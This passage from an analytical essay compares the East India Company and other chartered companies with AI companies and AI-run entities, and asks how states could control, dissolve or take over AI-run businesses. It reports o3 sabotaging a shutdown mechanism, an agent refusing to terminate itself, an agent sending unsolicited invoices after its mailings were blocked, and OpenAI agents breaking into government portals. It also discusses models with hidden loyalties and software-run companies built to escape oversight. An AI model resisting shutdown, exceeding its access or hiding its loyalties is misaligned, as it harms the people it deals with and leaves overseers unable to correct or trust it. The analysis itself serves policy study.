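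A dismissal in August 2026 showed that Petersson's claim is overstated. The dismissed worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it had written (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Luna eventually recommended dismissal, but people reviewed the decision and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*).

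The café's agent, Mona, began in April with a budget of $21,000. It arranged electricity, found wholesalers and got a permit for outdoor seating, but it also bought 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). Andon Labs blamed the model's limited working memory, since Mona could no longer see its earlier orders. In about a month the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000, some of it on setting up. Trade was still poor in November, when the café made fewer than ten sales on most days and the cost of running the AI often matched or exceeded the day's revenue (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*).

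Two shorter tests covered more models. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven models $300, a computer, a bank account and 72 hours to make as much money as it could. They earned nothing from customers, spent $360 of their money and used about $2,800 worth of computing. When email providers blocked one agent's mass mailings, it sent strangers 50 invoices for $12,350 of work nobody had ordered, because the payment company would deliver them. Bottleneck's staff stopped the agent and cancelled the invoices.

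Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* followed at the end of November 2026, with stricter rules and some of the best models available. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and could advertise but not send unsolicited messages (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
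|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, a combined $2,742 before computing costs. GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least. In Andon Labs' simulation *Vending-Bench 2*, an earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, had turned $500 into an average of about $15,500 over a year of running a vending machine. Three days is a very short trial, and many human-run businesses also lose money in their first week. But the gap between the real and simulated results suggests that agents can already handle much of a small firm's administration but are still poor at finding real customers. That could change quickly, since the best scores in the simulation have been rising by about $800 a month.

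People supplied the money in all these cases and could shut the business down, and nobody reports an agent resisting its owner. Lichtenberg describes another Andon agent that refused when a journalist asked it to terminate itself and hand control to a human. The same agent had rejected a forged letter of authority, so it may only have been cautious about orders from strangers.

### The powers compared

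The table compares what the East India Company held at its height with what AI companies and AI-run entities hold in late 2026.

| Power | East India Company | AI companies | AI-run entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Taxes and trade | Sales and investment | A few sales, usually at a loss |
| Force | About 200,000 soldiers | No troops, but military contracts | None |
| Territory | Much of India | Offices and data centres under state law | A leased shop and a café |
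| Law-making | Regulations and courts for whole provinces | Terms of service | Workplace rules that people enforce |
| Money | Its own coins | No official currency | Ordinary bank accounts |
| Diplomacy | Treaties with Indian rulers | Contracts and talks with governments | Permits and supplier accounts |
| Political influence | MPs and loans to the state | Lobbying and election spending | None of their own |
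| Infrastructure | Ships, forts and a civil service | Data centres, cloud services and AI models | None; they rent it from AI companies |

Taxation is the largest difference. A farmer in Bengal had to pay taxes to the East India Company regardless of what he thought of its government, while an AI company's customers can usually cancel. AI companies also need other people's permission to use land. Dalrymple's essay in DT Next reports that local opposition blocked or delayed 75 large data-centre projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026.

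The firms do make rules that affect many people. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) cites the scholar Vili Lehdonvirta's view that technology giants rule the internet like autocrats. That is a fair description for a trader whose income depends on one online marketplace, but the marketplace cannot imprison the trader, who can sue it in a court it does not run.

Facebook announced a digital currency called Libra in 2019, but its backers abandoned it in early 2022 after regulators objected. As an example of diplomacy, Singh and Reuel cite OpenAI's and Microsoft's part in negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. That was closer to lobbying over a law than to making a treaty, and the Company did plenty of lobbying too.

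### Reasons to doubt the analogy

Strictly speaking, AI companies have no sovereign powers for states to reclaim. None has received the right to tax or judge people from a government or taken it by conquest. A government that broke up an AI company would not have to find new rulers for a province or new employers for an army, which were among the main difficulties in India and at Red River.

AI companies have no chartered monopoly. The Crown let the East India Company seize its competitors' ships, but anyone with enough money can start an AI company. But the lack of a charter also helps existing AI companies, because they have no privilege that will lapse unless a legislature renews it. The expiry dates on the East India Company's privileges did more than anything else to end its trade.

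States are also much stronger than they were. Britain once had a smaller army than the East India Company and waited months for its orders to reach India, whereas an American court's order can reach a technology executive in California within a day. Singh and Reuel quote a 2023 paper, *Leviathan vs Goliath*, which concludes that big technology firms are unlikely to replace states, because firms with economic power do not necessarily aim to replace political power or have the means to. It also warns that rich firms may "capture, subdue or, at times, ignore" governments. The East India Company did all three in Britain without trying to replace Parliament.

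Competition among AI developers gives governments another advantage. In the winter of 2025–26 the Pentagon ordered Anthropic to let it use the company's models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The president then told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Defense Department labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic sued. The government could stop using Anthropic's models more easily because it had similar contracts with three of the company's competitors. The Dutch Republic had no alternative to the VOC, which had absorbed all its main rivals in 1602.

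The dispute is good evidence that the American government can still punish an AI company, but it is less reassuring about how the government will use that power. As Dalrymple observes, Parliament intervened in 1773 to restrain a company's violence, whereas the American government wanted a company to remove its own restraints.

Competition may not last. Zuckerman notes in *AI's railroad to corruption* that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, which only the best-financed companies can afford. He prefers to compare AI with the American railways of the late nineteenth century. Railway building took 2.24 per cent of national output a year between 1870 and 1890. He cites an economist's estimate that American spending on data centres will total $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, or 3.63 per cent of output a year. The railways are a better comparison for today's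 AI companies than the East India Company in Bengal, because the railway companies corrupted politicians and could decide which towns prospered by choosing where to lay track, but did not govern the towns.

### Control without territory

The main reply to these objections is that a company may no longer need land or soldiers to have power over a state. Teachout (2025), in *When It Comes to Understanding the Dangers Posed by Big Tech*, warns that the collapse of one of the three largest technology firms could cause "societal mayhem", because so much else depends on their computing services. The political scientist Allison Stanger makes a stronger claim, summarised in Berkman Klein Center's *AI Raj* (2025), that technology firms are repeating the Company's colonisation of India much faster, by capturing information systems, critical infrastructure and money.

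Stanger's main example is DOGE, the cost-cutting body that Musk led inside the American government in 2025. It is a weak example of corporate power, because the president gave DOGE its access to government systems and could take it away. Starlink is a better example, because Musk could affect a battle near Crimea without holding public office, as Ukraine had no comparable network to switch to.

The Hudson's Bay Company is probably a closer precedent than the East India Company for the power a firm gains when others depend on it. Many families in northern Canada still depended on Hudson's Bay shops and credit after the company stopped governing. A government that relied on one firm's AI models could be in a similar position, even if it had never granted the firm any authority.

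States can withhold infrastructure too. Singh and Reuel note that AI companies need electricity, often from state-owned grids, and advanced chips, whose sale governments can restrict. Each side therefore depends on the other, much as the Crown needed loans from the East India Company and the Company needed the Crown to protect its monopoly. China plans to reduce its own dependence with two state-backed satellite networks totalling more than 27,000 satellites.

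An AI-run entity could also become powerful in this way, by operating something essential more cheaply than people can. Nothing that AI systems run today is close to essential; one example is a café that sells fewer than ten items a day. If an AI-run entity did become essential, a government would have fewer people to put pressure on than it had with any chartered company. Dalrymple quotes Edward Thurlow, who presided over part of Hastings's trial, as saying that corporations have "neither bodies to be punished nor souls to be condemned". This could be literally true of an entity with no human managers, but it was only partly true of the chartered companies, because a king could arrest their members and a minister could dismiss or pension off their officials.

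## Whether legal and financial controls would work on AI-run entities

States controlled the chartered companies through charters they could end, privileges that expired, loans, directors they could summon and property they could seize. Most of these controls required someone the state could hold responsible for the company. Under existing American law, an AI-run entity could probably take a legal form that has no such person.

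### Companies without members

An AI system cannot own property or sign a contract in its own name, but it could do both through a company. An ordinary corporation is a poor fit because Delaware, for example, requires directors to be human. A limited liability company (LLC) is much more flexible because its owners, called members, set most of its rules in a private contract, the operating agreement.

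The legal scholar Shawn Bayern first described an LLC with no members in 2014. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern 2019) explains how to create one. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member. The founder then adopts an operating agreement under which a particular piece of software controls the company's actions, transfers the software and its equipment to the company, and resigns. The company can still buy a house or sue a customer, but it has no human owner or manager.

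Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, objects that an LLC cannot continue after its last member leaves. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", and Scherer expects courts to reject as absurd any reading that leaves software in charge. Bayern replies that the definition does not apply where the context requires otherwise, and that the same statute allows for periods without members. Under a model law that several states have copied, a company without members must dissolve after 90 days, but Bayern thinks the operating agreement can change that period. Virginia lets people form an LLC with no members and sets no default time limit for finding one.

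Bayern reads the statutes carefully, but legislators wrote these provisions mainly for companies waiting for a buyer. A judge in a fraud case might well refuse to extend them to a permanent business.

The dispute may not matter much, because Bayern also describes ways to get nearly the same result as a company with no members while still having members. Two LLCs can own each other after their founder leaves both. Or a founder can pay 1,000 strangers a small sum to become members, require 990 of them to approve any change, and pay 20 of them to vote against everything, so that no change can pass. In a post for Oxford's law faculty blog, Bayern (2019) asks whether such a company differs from one with no members. A dishonest founder could also invent a member.

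An algorithm can control a company if just one state permits it, because courts elsewhere leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state that chartered it. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, concludes that governments' competition for charters makes it "virtually impossible" for any of them to regulate algorithms' control of companies. LoPucki adds that American governments cannot even find out who controls the companies they charter.

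In *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, Brensing (2026) thinks later laws on disclosing ownership have partly met this concern. That is more convincing for the European Union than for the United States, which in March 2025 exempted companies formed there from reporting their owners to the Treasury.

Brensing finds that no jurisdiction has a law specifically on algorithms forming companies. *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) describes how some American states have made it easier for code to run a company. Idaho and Utah have barred legal personhood for AI, but this would probably not stop Bayern's method, because the legal person in it is the company, not the software.

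### Dissolution as an off-switch

Several prominent people, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, fear that giving AI systems rights would make it harder to shut down a dangerous one. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) answer that this problem does not arise for AI systems that are persons only in the way a corporation is. Unlike human beings, who have fundamental rights that no state can revoke, a corporation exists only because a state created it, so the state can also dissolve it. They conclude that this power is an off-switch "already in place".

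Most of their paper concerns a harder case, in which the law recognises some future AI systems as persons in the way it recognises humans. They argue that the law could still require an off-switch if the switch suspended a system reversibly and kept a copy of its memory and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Permanent deletion would be much harder to justify.

American officials usually need legal grounds, and often a court's agreement, to dissolve a company, even though Alexander and Simon are right that a corporation has no human right to exist. New York tried to dissolve the National Rifle Association but could not get a court to agree.

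Dissolving a company eventually ends its legal existence, but does not by itself stop the software that runs it. Bayern points out that a dissolved company can spend years winding up its affairs, and can still sue, collect debts and sell property in that time. The same software might remain in charge during this period.

### A company in three places

Suppose an AI system makes all the decisions for a Wyoming LLC that sells online storage. The company has $2 million in a New York bank, holds some cryptocurrency, and rents computers from a data centre in Finland. After it sends false invoices to thousands of people, a Wyoming court dissolves it.

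The order works best at changing the company's registered status. Wyoming updates its public register, and anyone who checks it can see that the company should no longer take on new business. Existing contracts remain in force, so someone has to collect what the company is owed, pay its creditors and end its leases. Members or managers would normally do this, but here the court would probably have to appoint a receiver to take control of the company's property.

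American states must generally honour one another's court judgments, so the receiver could have the Wyoming judgment recognised in New York and take over the bank account. The bank would probably freeze the account as soon as it heard about the order. But software can send a payment in seconds, so officials would need to freeze the money before telling the company anything.

Courts might be able to seize an AI-run entity's property without finding its owner. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) explains that a court can take possession of property in its territory when the owner is unknown or absent. Its examples include an 1828 American case against 422 casks of wine. The Crown's lawyers did not have this option against Massachusetts in 1683 and had to deliver a writ to the colony's leaders.

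In Finland the receiver would have less power. A Finnish court might accept that the company no longer existed, since many countries leave that question to the law of the place of registration. The receiver would probably still need a Finnish order to make the data centre hand anything over. The 2019 Hague convention on enforcing court judgments abroad excludes judgments on the dissolution of companies. Freezing the New York account might work better, because the data centre would eventually cut off a customer who stopped paying.

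The company could keep paying if it had enough cryptocurrency. Bayern (2014) explains in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* that software can hold and send bitcoin without a bank or its identity checks. The receiver could not move the coins without the private key, a secret code that might exist only on the computers in Finland.

A court order dissolving an AI-run company would not apply to other copies of the AI model that ran it. If the company rented the model from an AI provider, many other customers would be using it too, and the court would have no reason to end their access. If the company ran a model that anyone can download, there would be copies all over the world.

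The order also would not stop the founder, or another copy of the software, from setting up a new LLC in another state the next day. Creditors can recover property that a company gave away to cheat them, and courts sometimes treat a new firm as a continuation of the old one. But courts usually look for the same owners, managers or premises, and the new LLC might have none of these. New York could not stop the sugar refiners from reorganising in New Jersey in the 1890s, even though they were much easier to follow than such an LLC would be.

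Dissolution could therefore seriously harm an AI-run business that depended on its name, its bank and honest customers, but it would do much less harm to one that had prepared for it.

### People to summon and money to withhold

Courts made the chartered companies obey by acting on the people who ran them, as King's Bench did with the East India Company's directors in 1816. A judge could summon all 1,000 members of Bayern's hypothetical software-run company, but none of them could change what it did. The software might comply to avoid a fine, but the judge could not threaten it with prison.

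The state could still put pressure on the people who serve an AI-run entity. An American LLC has to name an agent in its home state to receive legal papers. The entity's bank, computing supplier and AI model developer all have human managers. These people could not surrender the entity's powers the way the Hudson's Bay Company's leaders surrendered theirs in 1869, but they could stop serving it. This is a cruder form of control than governments had over the chartered companies, because a supplier can help shut a business down but cannot agree to reforms like those the East India Company's directors accepted in 1784.

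Governments also gained control when a company needed public money, as the East India Company did in 1772. Today's AI-run businesses need money too, but they get it from private backers, who can close them whenever they like. A profitable entity with no members would be harder to control through its need for money, because it would pay no dividends and could save all its profits for a crisis. If it did need a rescue, it would have no shareholders to lobby for one, and a government could let it fail unless too many people depended on its services.

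### The A-corp

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a new kind of company that AI systems would run but identifiable people would have to own. It is meant to show which person is behind an AI system's actions and which system acted. Identifying the system can be very hard. In their main example, a householder lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant launches seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives to ask about a hack of a defence contractor's network, and some of the AI systems involved no longer exist.

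A public registry would list each A-corp's owners and the code needed to check its digital signature. The AI system managing the A-corp would hold the private key that produces the signature, and could give other AI systems limited permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100. A bank or supplier could check a signature against the registry almost instantly. The law would treat every properly signed action as the A-corp's own, even if the manager had trusted the wrong AI system with its key.

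The registry could also publish limits on an agent's authority. For instance, an agent might be allowed to commit the A-corp to no more than $10,000, in one market, until a certain date. This would bring back something like the limits in early company charters.

Arbel and colleagues also want AI systems to have something to lose. An AI system needs money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, so the threat of losing them could influence it even if it feels nothing. They expect managers to share control only with AI systems that have compatible goals, because any other system might waste the A-corp's money or get it fined. A-corps whose managers chose badly would run out of money. Each surviving A-corp would behave like a single agent, which the law could punish or reward. A copy of a model that escaped from its developer would have no A-corp, and would struggle to buy computing power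 from law-abiding suppliers.

Arbel and colleagues argue that voluntary registration would not be enough, because pedestrians cannot check an AI-driven car's credentials before it hits them, and people who buy illegal goods would rather not know whom they are dealing with. They would eventually require AI systems to use A-corps for significant public dealings and require businesses to check their credentials. They would also control access to American customers and computing power to deal with companies that move to lax jurisdictions.

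In the Wyoming example, these rules would give the receiver a list of human owners and make it harder for an unregistered successor to trade.

The argument about deterrence is less secure. A fine will not deter an AI system that expects to gain more by breaking the law, or whose task will be over before a court can act. It is also hard to know what a particular system will treat as a loss. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. The model resisted less when its instructions described the shutdown as happening to "the machine" instead of to itself. If wording can change how a system responds to shutdown, lawmakers cannot safely assume that an AI system will try to avoid losing its company's money.

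Assets can also make a company harder to control, since it can spend them on political influence, as the East India Company did. Arbel and colleagues suggest that A-corps that benefit from trade would help restrain a dangerous one. That is possible, but rivals can also merge, as the two English East India companies did in 1709.

Brensing proposes a more cautious structure, in which AI systems would run operating companies owned by a holding company under human control. The holding company would bear ultimate liability, and a court would have people to summon, provided they could overrule the AI systems in practice. A pilot using EU limited companies is in development.

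### Chesterman's objections to AI personhood

Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, accepts that most legal systems could make an AI system a legal person but thinks that for now none should do so. He rejects the comparison with corporations because a corporation is a group of people, and its decisions can ultimately be traced to them. Making an AI system a legal person could instead shield people from responsibility. If a driverless car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to claim damages from the car, which might own nothing.

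Chesterman also does not think that business needs AI systems to be legal persons. American law already recognises contracts that software makes for a user, and it generally treats the software's mistakes as the user's. He would rather make AI systems' actions traceable, impose strict duties to oversee the systems, and require financial security against the harm they might do.

He would still allow companies designed for AI systems, as long as the usual rules on limited liability applied. His position is fairly close to that of Arbel and colleagues, who also want identifiable people and money behind every AI system. Under their plan, however, an A-corp's owners would normally risk only what they had invested. Courts could hold owners liable if they had put in too little money, and legislators could later remove the limit on liability.

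Chesterman has the better argument on compensation. A court would decide that an A-corp had too little money only after the company had hurt someone, when its owner might be bankrupt or abroad. Compulsory insurance or a minimum amount of capital would protect victims better. But the duty of oversight he proposes works only if people can carry it out. Arbel and colleagues point out that people who use an agent to save themselves work can't check every decision it makes. In a company without members, nobody has that duty, which is a good reason to ban such companies.

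### Licences as renewable charters

A legislature could restore the renewal date by requiring any company that operates without human decision-makers to hold a licence that expires after, say, two years. The company would have to show that it deserved another term. Officials could then stop it without proving misconduct, which they have to do when they ask a court to dissolve a company.

Parts of this idea appear in other proposals. Arbel and colleagues suggest that voters could limit an A-corp's size based on its record of trustworthiness. Alexander and Simon propose periodic or continual safety reviews for AI systems that have human-like rights.

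A licence would work best if it governed access to banks, computing power and customers. If it governed only incorporation, a company could incorporate in a state that did not require a licence. Banks and computing suppliers could check the licence before each transaction and refuse to deal with a company whose licence had lapsed. Web browsers already make a similar check and warn users when a site's security certificate has expired.

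The chartered companies' history suggests keeping licence terms short. The East India Company conquered much of India between charter renewals, and the Second Bank of the United States used its last years to put pressure on the government. A state should also avoid depending on licence fees, or it may come to prefer payment to reform, as the Dutch Republic did with the VOC. Even a short licence would give the state little control if switching the entity off would do too much harm. Regulators would therefore need to be strictest while an entity was still small.

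The new US state laws on frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models) do not create licences of this kind. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. It also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, to get round controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Arbel and colleagues note that the law does not specify how to decide which AI system has escaped control when a model runs as millions of copies.

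New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million. New York has also opened a register on which these developers must file, but officials cannot refuse to register a developer on the grounds that it is unsafe.

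Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires annual independent audits from 2028. These audits recur regularly, as charter renewals did, and could give officials evidence they would otherwise lack. But a developer does not need the state's approval after each audit to stay in business.

All three laws apply to the companies that develop the most advanced models, not to the businesses that use them, so the laws would not cover an AI-run shop or café. An AI-run entity that trained such a model and earned enough money would have to publish its safety plans and report incidents like any other large developer. None of the laws would require it to have a human in charge.

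## Whether states could take over or do without an AI-run entity

A court order or an expired licence stops an AI-run entity only if officials can enforce it and the country can manage without whatever the entity provides. Governments dealt with the chartered companies using ships, troops and officials willing to change employer, and they usually had years to prepare. Governments today would have little trouble with an AI-run shop or café, but much more with an AI system they had come to rely on. The nearest evidence comes from disputes with SpaceX and Anthropic, which are both run by people.

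### Data centres have addresses

States have far more force than any AI company or AI-run entity, and they can usually find the equipment that AI runs on. The most advanced AI needs thousands of specialised chips, which sit in large buildings and use a lot of electricity. Police can enter a data centre and a power company can disconnect it, whereas the Stuart kings had no similar facility to shut down in Massachusetts.

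In June 2026 the American government showed how quickly it can now act against an AI company. According to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals on 12 June from using two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main supplier of cloud computing, had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards that let the model look for software flaws hackers could exploit. Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* reports that the ban covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company switched off both models for every customer the same day. Fable 5 came back after eighteen days, but only government-approved American organisations could use Mythos 5.

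Anthropic obeyed at once because it had managers who understood the order and a business to lose. If an AI-run entity ignored a similar order, officials could go to the data centre that ran it, provided they knew which one it was and it was in their own country. A rival government might prefer to protect an entity that was causing trouble for its competitors.

Officials also have to notice that something is wrong before they can switch off an agent, however easily they could find its computers. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes several intrusions by OpenAI's agents in 2026. Some agents accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the American financial regulator. OpenAI did not notice these intrusions, which were found by researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory. In June another agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health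 system. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox.

### Replacing a supplier

The American government has recently threatened two of its most important technology suppliers, with very different results. Marcuzzi and Terzi describe how, when President Trump and Elon Musk fell out in 2025, Trump threatened to cut SpaceX's government contracts and Musk threatened to decommission Dragon, the capsule that carries American astronauts to the International Space Station. No other American spacecraft was ready to do that job. Musk withdrew his threat within hours, and the government went on using SpaceX.

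The Pentagon carried out its threat against Anthropic. The dates here come from a court opinion, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. Anthropic refused to give up its restrictions on 26 February, and on 6 March the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

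Although the Pentagon had other suppliers, it had let itself depend on Anthropic for its classified work. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, admitted that being "solely reliant on one model" had been a mistake, whoever made the model. On 10 September, the week after the 180 days ran out, he estimated that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models, and he expected to move the rest by the end of the month (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

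In October the technology chief of Palantir, which builds some of the military's main software, said the replacement was complete and had not affected operations (Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both men had reasons to make the change sound easy. One official told Vincent that Claude did in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems. But the official attributed the difference to features the government's platform lacked, such as the ability to build agents, so the comparison is weak evidence about the quality of the replacement models.

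The Pentagon therefore needed about six months to replace most of what one AI company provided, with at least two competitors, OpenAI and xAI, ready to take over. That was fast enough for a contract dispute, but it would be dangerously slow if the AI system itself were the threat, because the government would have to keep relying on the system while replacing it.

### Why rivalry protects a dominant firm

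Marcuzzi and Terzi explain how SpaceX became hard to replace. They calculate that its share of all mass launched into orbit rose from under 10 per cent in 2014 to almost 80 per cent in 2025. In the American market it reached 94 per cent, although NASA had tried to preserve competition.

Reusable rockets save money only if they fly often, and outside customers did not need that many launches. SpaceX created the demand by building Starlink, whose satellites accounted for 72 per cent of its launches in 2025. Frequent launches lowered its costs, which let it launch more satellites, and revenue from the satellites funded improvements to the rockets. Competitors without a reusable rocket or a satellite network of their own found it harder to catch up each year. Marcuzzi and Terzi estimate that SpaceX is about ten years ahead.

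They argue that rivalry between states then discourages regulation. A government that restrains its leading firm risks falling behind a foreign competitor, so it leaves the firm alone and becomes more dependent on it. The firm can also pull its government's foreign policy toward its own interests. The VOC worked against Dutch diplomats who wanted to reconcile with Portugal, and for decades it resisted a settlement with England over the killings at Amboyna, even though the two countries shared enemies.

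The American government's treatment of AI companies fits this theory only in part. On 29 September 2026, about twenty technology executives and investors signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen writes that it encourages companies to adopt internal controls and hire outside auditors, who would report to a committee. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, says this committee is each company's own board. No public authority receives the reports or can impose a penalty. This looks like the restraint Marcuzzi and Terzi would predict, although Görgen does not show that competition with China caused it.

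Yet earlier that year, the same government had blacklisted one of the country's leading AI companies and forced its best models off the market for more than two weeks. Rivalry may protect an industry more than it protects any single firm, at least while other firms can replace what that firm supplied.

Marcuzzi and Terzi propose five measures to reduce a government's dependence without weakening its leading firm, because they doubt governments would accept anything stricter. They say each measure has a precedent from the chartered companies, but they give none for the fifth.

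| Measure | Precedent they cite | How the precedent worked |
|---|---|---|
| Attach conditions to government purchases | Charter renewals | Large concessions in Britain, mostly payments in the Netherlands |
| Keep a second supplier | The Act of 1813, which opened trade with India | Well, but very late |
| Put a government representative on the board | The governor-general appointed in 1773 | Hastings stayed in office after the Commons called for his recall |
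| Buy a minority stake | Royal investment in the French and Portuguese companies | Badly for French investors, whose kings broke their promises |
| Coordinate purchases with allies | None | |

Some of these precedents match only loosely. The governor-general ruled Bengal and did not sit on the Company's board in London, so the six directors the Crown appointed from the 1850s are a closer match. The Portuguese crown put up 80 per cent of its company's capital, far more than a minority stake. Public directors and a public shareholding also failed to restrain the Second Bank of the United States.

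Only some of the measures would work on an AI-run entity. A government could still attach conditions to its purchases and keep a second supplier, because both depend on how the government spends its own money. The second supplier would have to use a different AI model, because two entities running on the same model might fail, or disobey, in the same way at the same time. Board seats and shares would give the government little control if the entity had no board and its owners could not change what it did.

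The study is mainly about one rocket company, and Marcuzzi and Terzi say only that the same pattern could apply to AI. The AI market looked different in 2026, when several companies had models of similar quality and a large customer could change suppliers in months. Their evidence will be more relevant if one AI company, or one AI-run entity, pulls far ahead.

### Cotra's argument about a small lead

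Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, argues that this could happen very quickly. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the future of AI, published the essay in June, a week before the Commerce Department's order. Her argument has four steps:

1. People will increasingly need AI to protect them from AI. Developers already need it to fix software flaws as fast as other AI systems find them, and armies will come to depend on it because their enemies do.
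2. The leading AI companies are only a few months apart.
3. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in capability.
4. No other company's AI could then protect people from the leader's AI, so the police and the armed forces would have to rely on the leader for protection, even against the leader itself.

A simple calculation illustrates the third step. If research ran ten times as fast as it does now, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

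Cotra describes two ways the leading company could use its position. It could train AI systems to obey its chief executive and sell them to the government, which she compares to having foreign double agents run the whole government. Or it could keep its best AI for itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the American military.

In both cases people at the company would still be in charge. Cotra also considers AI systems that obey nobody. She argues that developers will probably train the systems that run different countries' armies in similar ways, so the systems might cooperate against all the governments they were supposed to serve. This scenario is closer to the problem of an AI-run entity. It also reverses the usual effect of rivalry, because each government would have adopted the AI to protect itself from the others.

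The third step is the most doubtful. As Cotra acknowledges, it depends on how fast AI improves once it takes over the research. If a shortage of chips or the time needed for experiments slows that improvement, competitors could stay close. They could also copy the leader's methods or hire its staff. New weapons need factories and test sites, which take time to build and are hard to hide. The leader's AI would still run in data centres that the state could close.

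That last point is reassuring only if officials know what is inside the data centre. In June 2026, officials acted on a model that Anthropic had already released and Amazon's researchers had examined. If a company kept its best model for internal use, outsiders would have much less to examine.

Readers of the essay raised other objections. One thought governments were much more likely to partly or fully nationalise AI companies, then decide how to train the models and when to release them. Another suggested not letting AI reach the level of human AI researchers. That would avoid the problem, but it would need an agreement that rival companies and countries have so far shown little sign of making.

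Cotra's scenario may be unlikely, but it would leave governments far less time than they had with the chartered companies, perhaps a few months if she is right about the third step. The quickest of the seven states took six years to put its own people in charge of any part of a company's affairs, and nearly fourteen to end a company's rule.

She considers keeping several companies level with one another but doubts that anyone could arrange it precisely. A closer race would also leave each company less time to make its AI safe. She prefers two other rules, both of which would need an independent body to check compliance.

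She first proposes requiring companies to sell the public any model they use internally, so that nobody could build up a secret lead. But governments have been moving the other way. After the alarm over Fable 5, OpenAI also limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the government had approved, according to AP. A model that is good at finding software flaws is dangerous in a criminal's hands as well as its maker's. Giving public inspectors and a few competing firms access to every internal model would remove much of the secrecy with less risk.

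Cotra's second proposal would require companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive or anyone else from secretly training them otherwise. Unlike the rule on sales, this could also help with an AI-run entity, which would have no chief executive but would still run on a model that somebody had trained.

### Workers whose loyalty depends on training

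The officials and soldiers the Crown took over from the East India Company had motives that ministers could understand. They had salaries, pensions and families, and most of the British ones hoped to retire at home. An AI system's behaviour, by contrast, depends on how its developers trained it and on the instructions it receives.

In some ways, a state could take over an AI-run entity more easily than a chartered company. Once it seized the entity's computers, it could change the AI's instructions, retrain it, or replace it with another model. It would not have to pay for the AI workers' pensions or passage home. Its engineers could also keep the old model switched off while they studied it.

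A state that took over an AI-run entity would have difficulty knowing whom the AI served. If a developer had secretly trained a model to favour the developer, the model might work well for a new owner until the owner's interests conflicted with the developer's. A model with aims of its own might do the same. Officials could not rely on the model's own account of its loyalties, and testing would help only if they thought to test the situations in which it would act against them. By contrast, the East India Company's European soldiers protested openly about their transfer in 1859, which gave the government a chance to offer terms.

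The Pentagon raised a version of this problem in its dispute with Anthropic. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Hegseth warned a model's restrictions might make it shut down during a military operation, a prospect the judges called "deeply sobering". Anthropic had announced its restrictions and written them into its contracts, but a government would find it far harder to detect a deliberately hidden loyalty.

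Like Canada at Red River, a state that took over an AI-run entity might find few staff to inherit and nobody who understood how the entity worked. Replacing the AI would usually be safer than keeping it, but a government could do that only if it had prepared a substitute.

### The danger of a successful takeover

A government that acquired a large and obedient AI workforce would be more powerful than any that took over a chartered company. Human officials and soldiers can refuse orders, leak documents or resign. A president or prime minister who controlled how the AI was trained might never face a refusal. In 1783, Fox's opponents had a milder form of this fear about what he would do with the East India Company's appointments.

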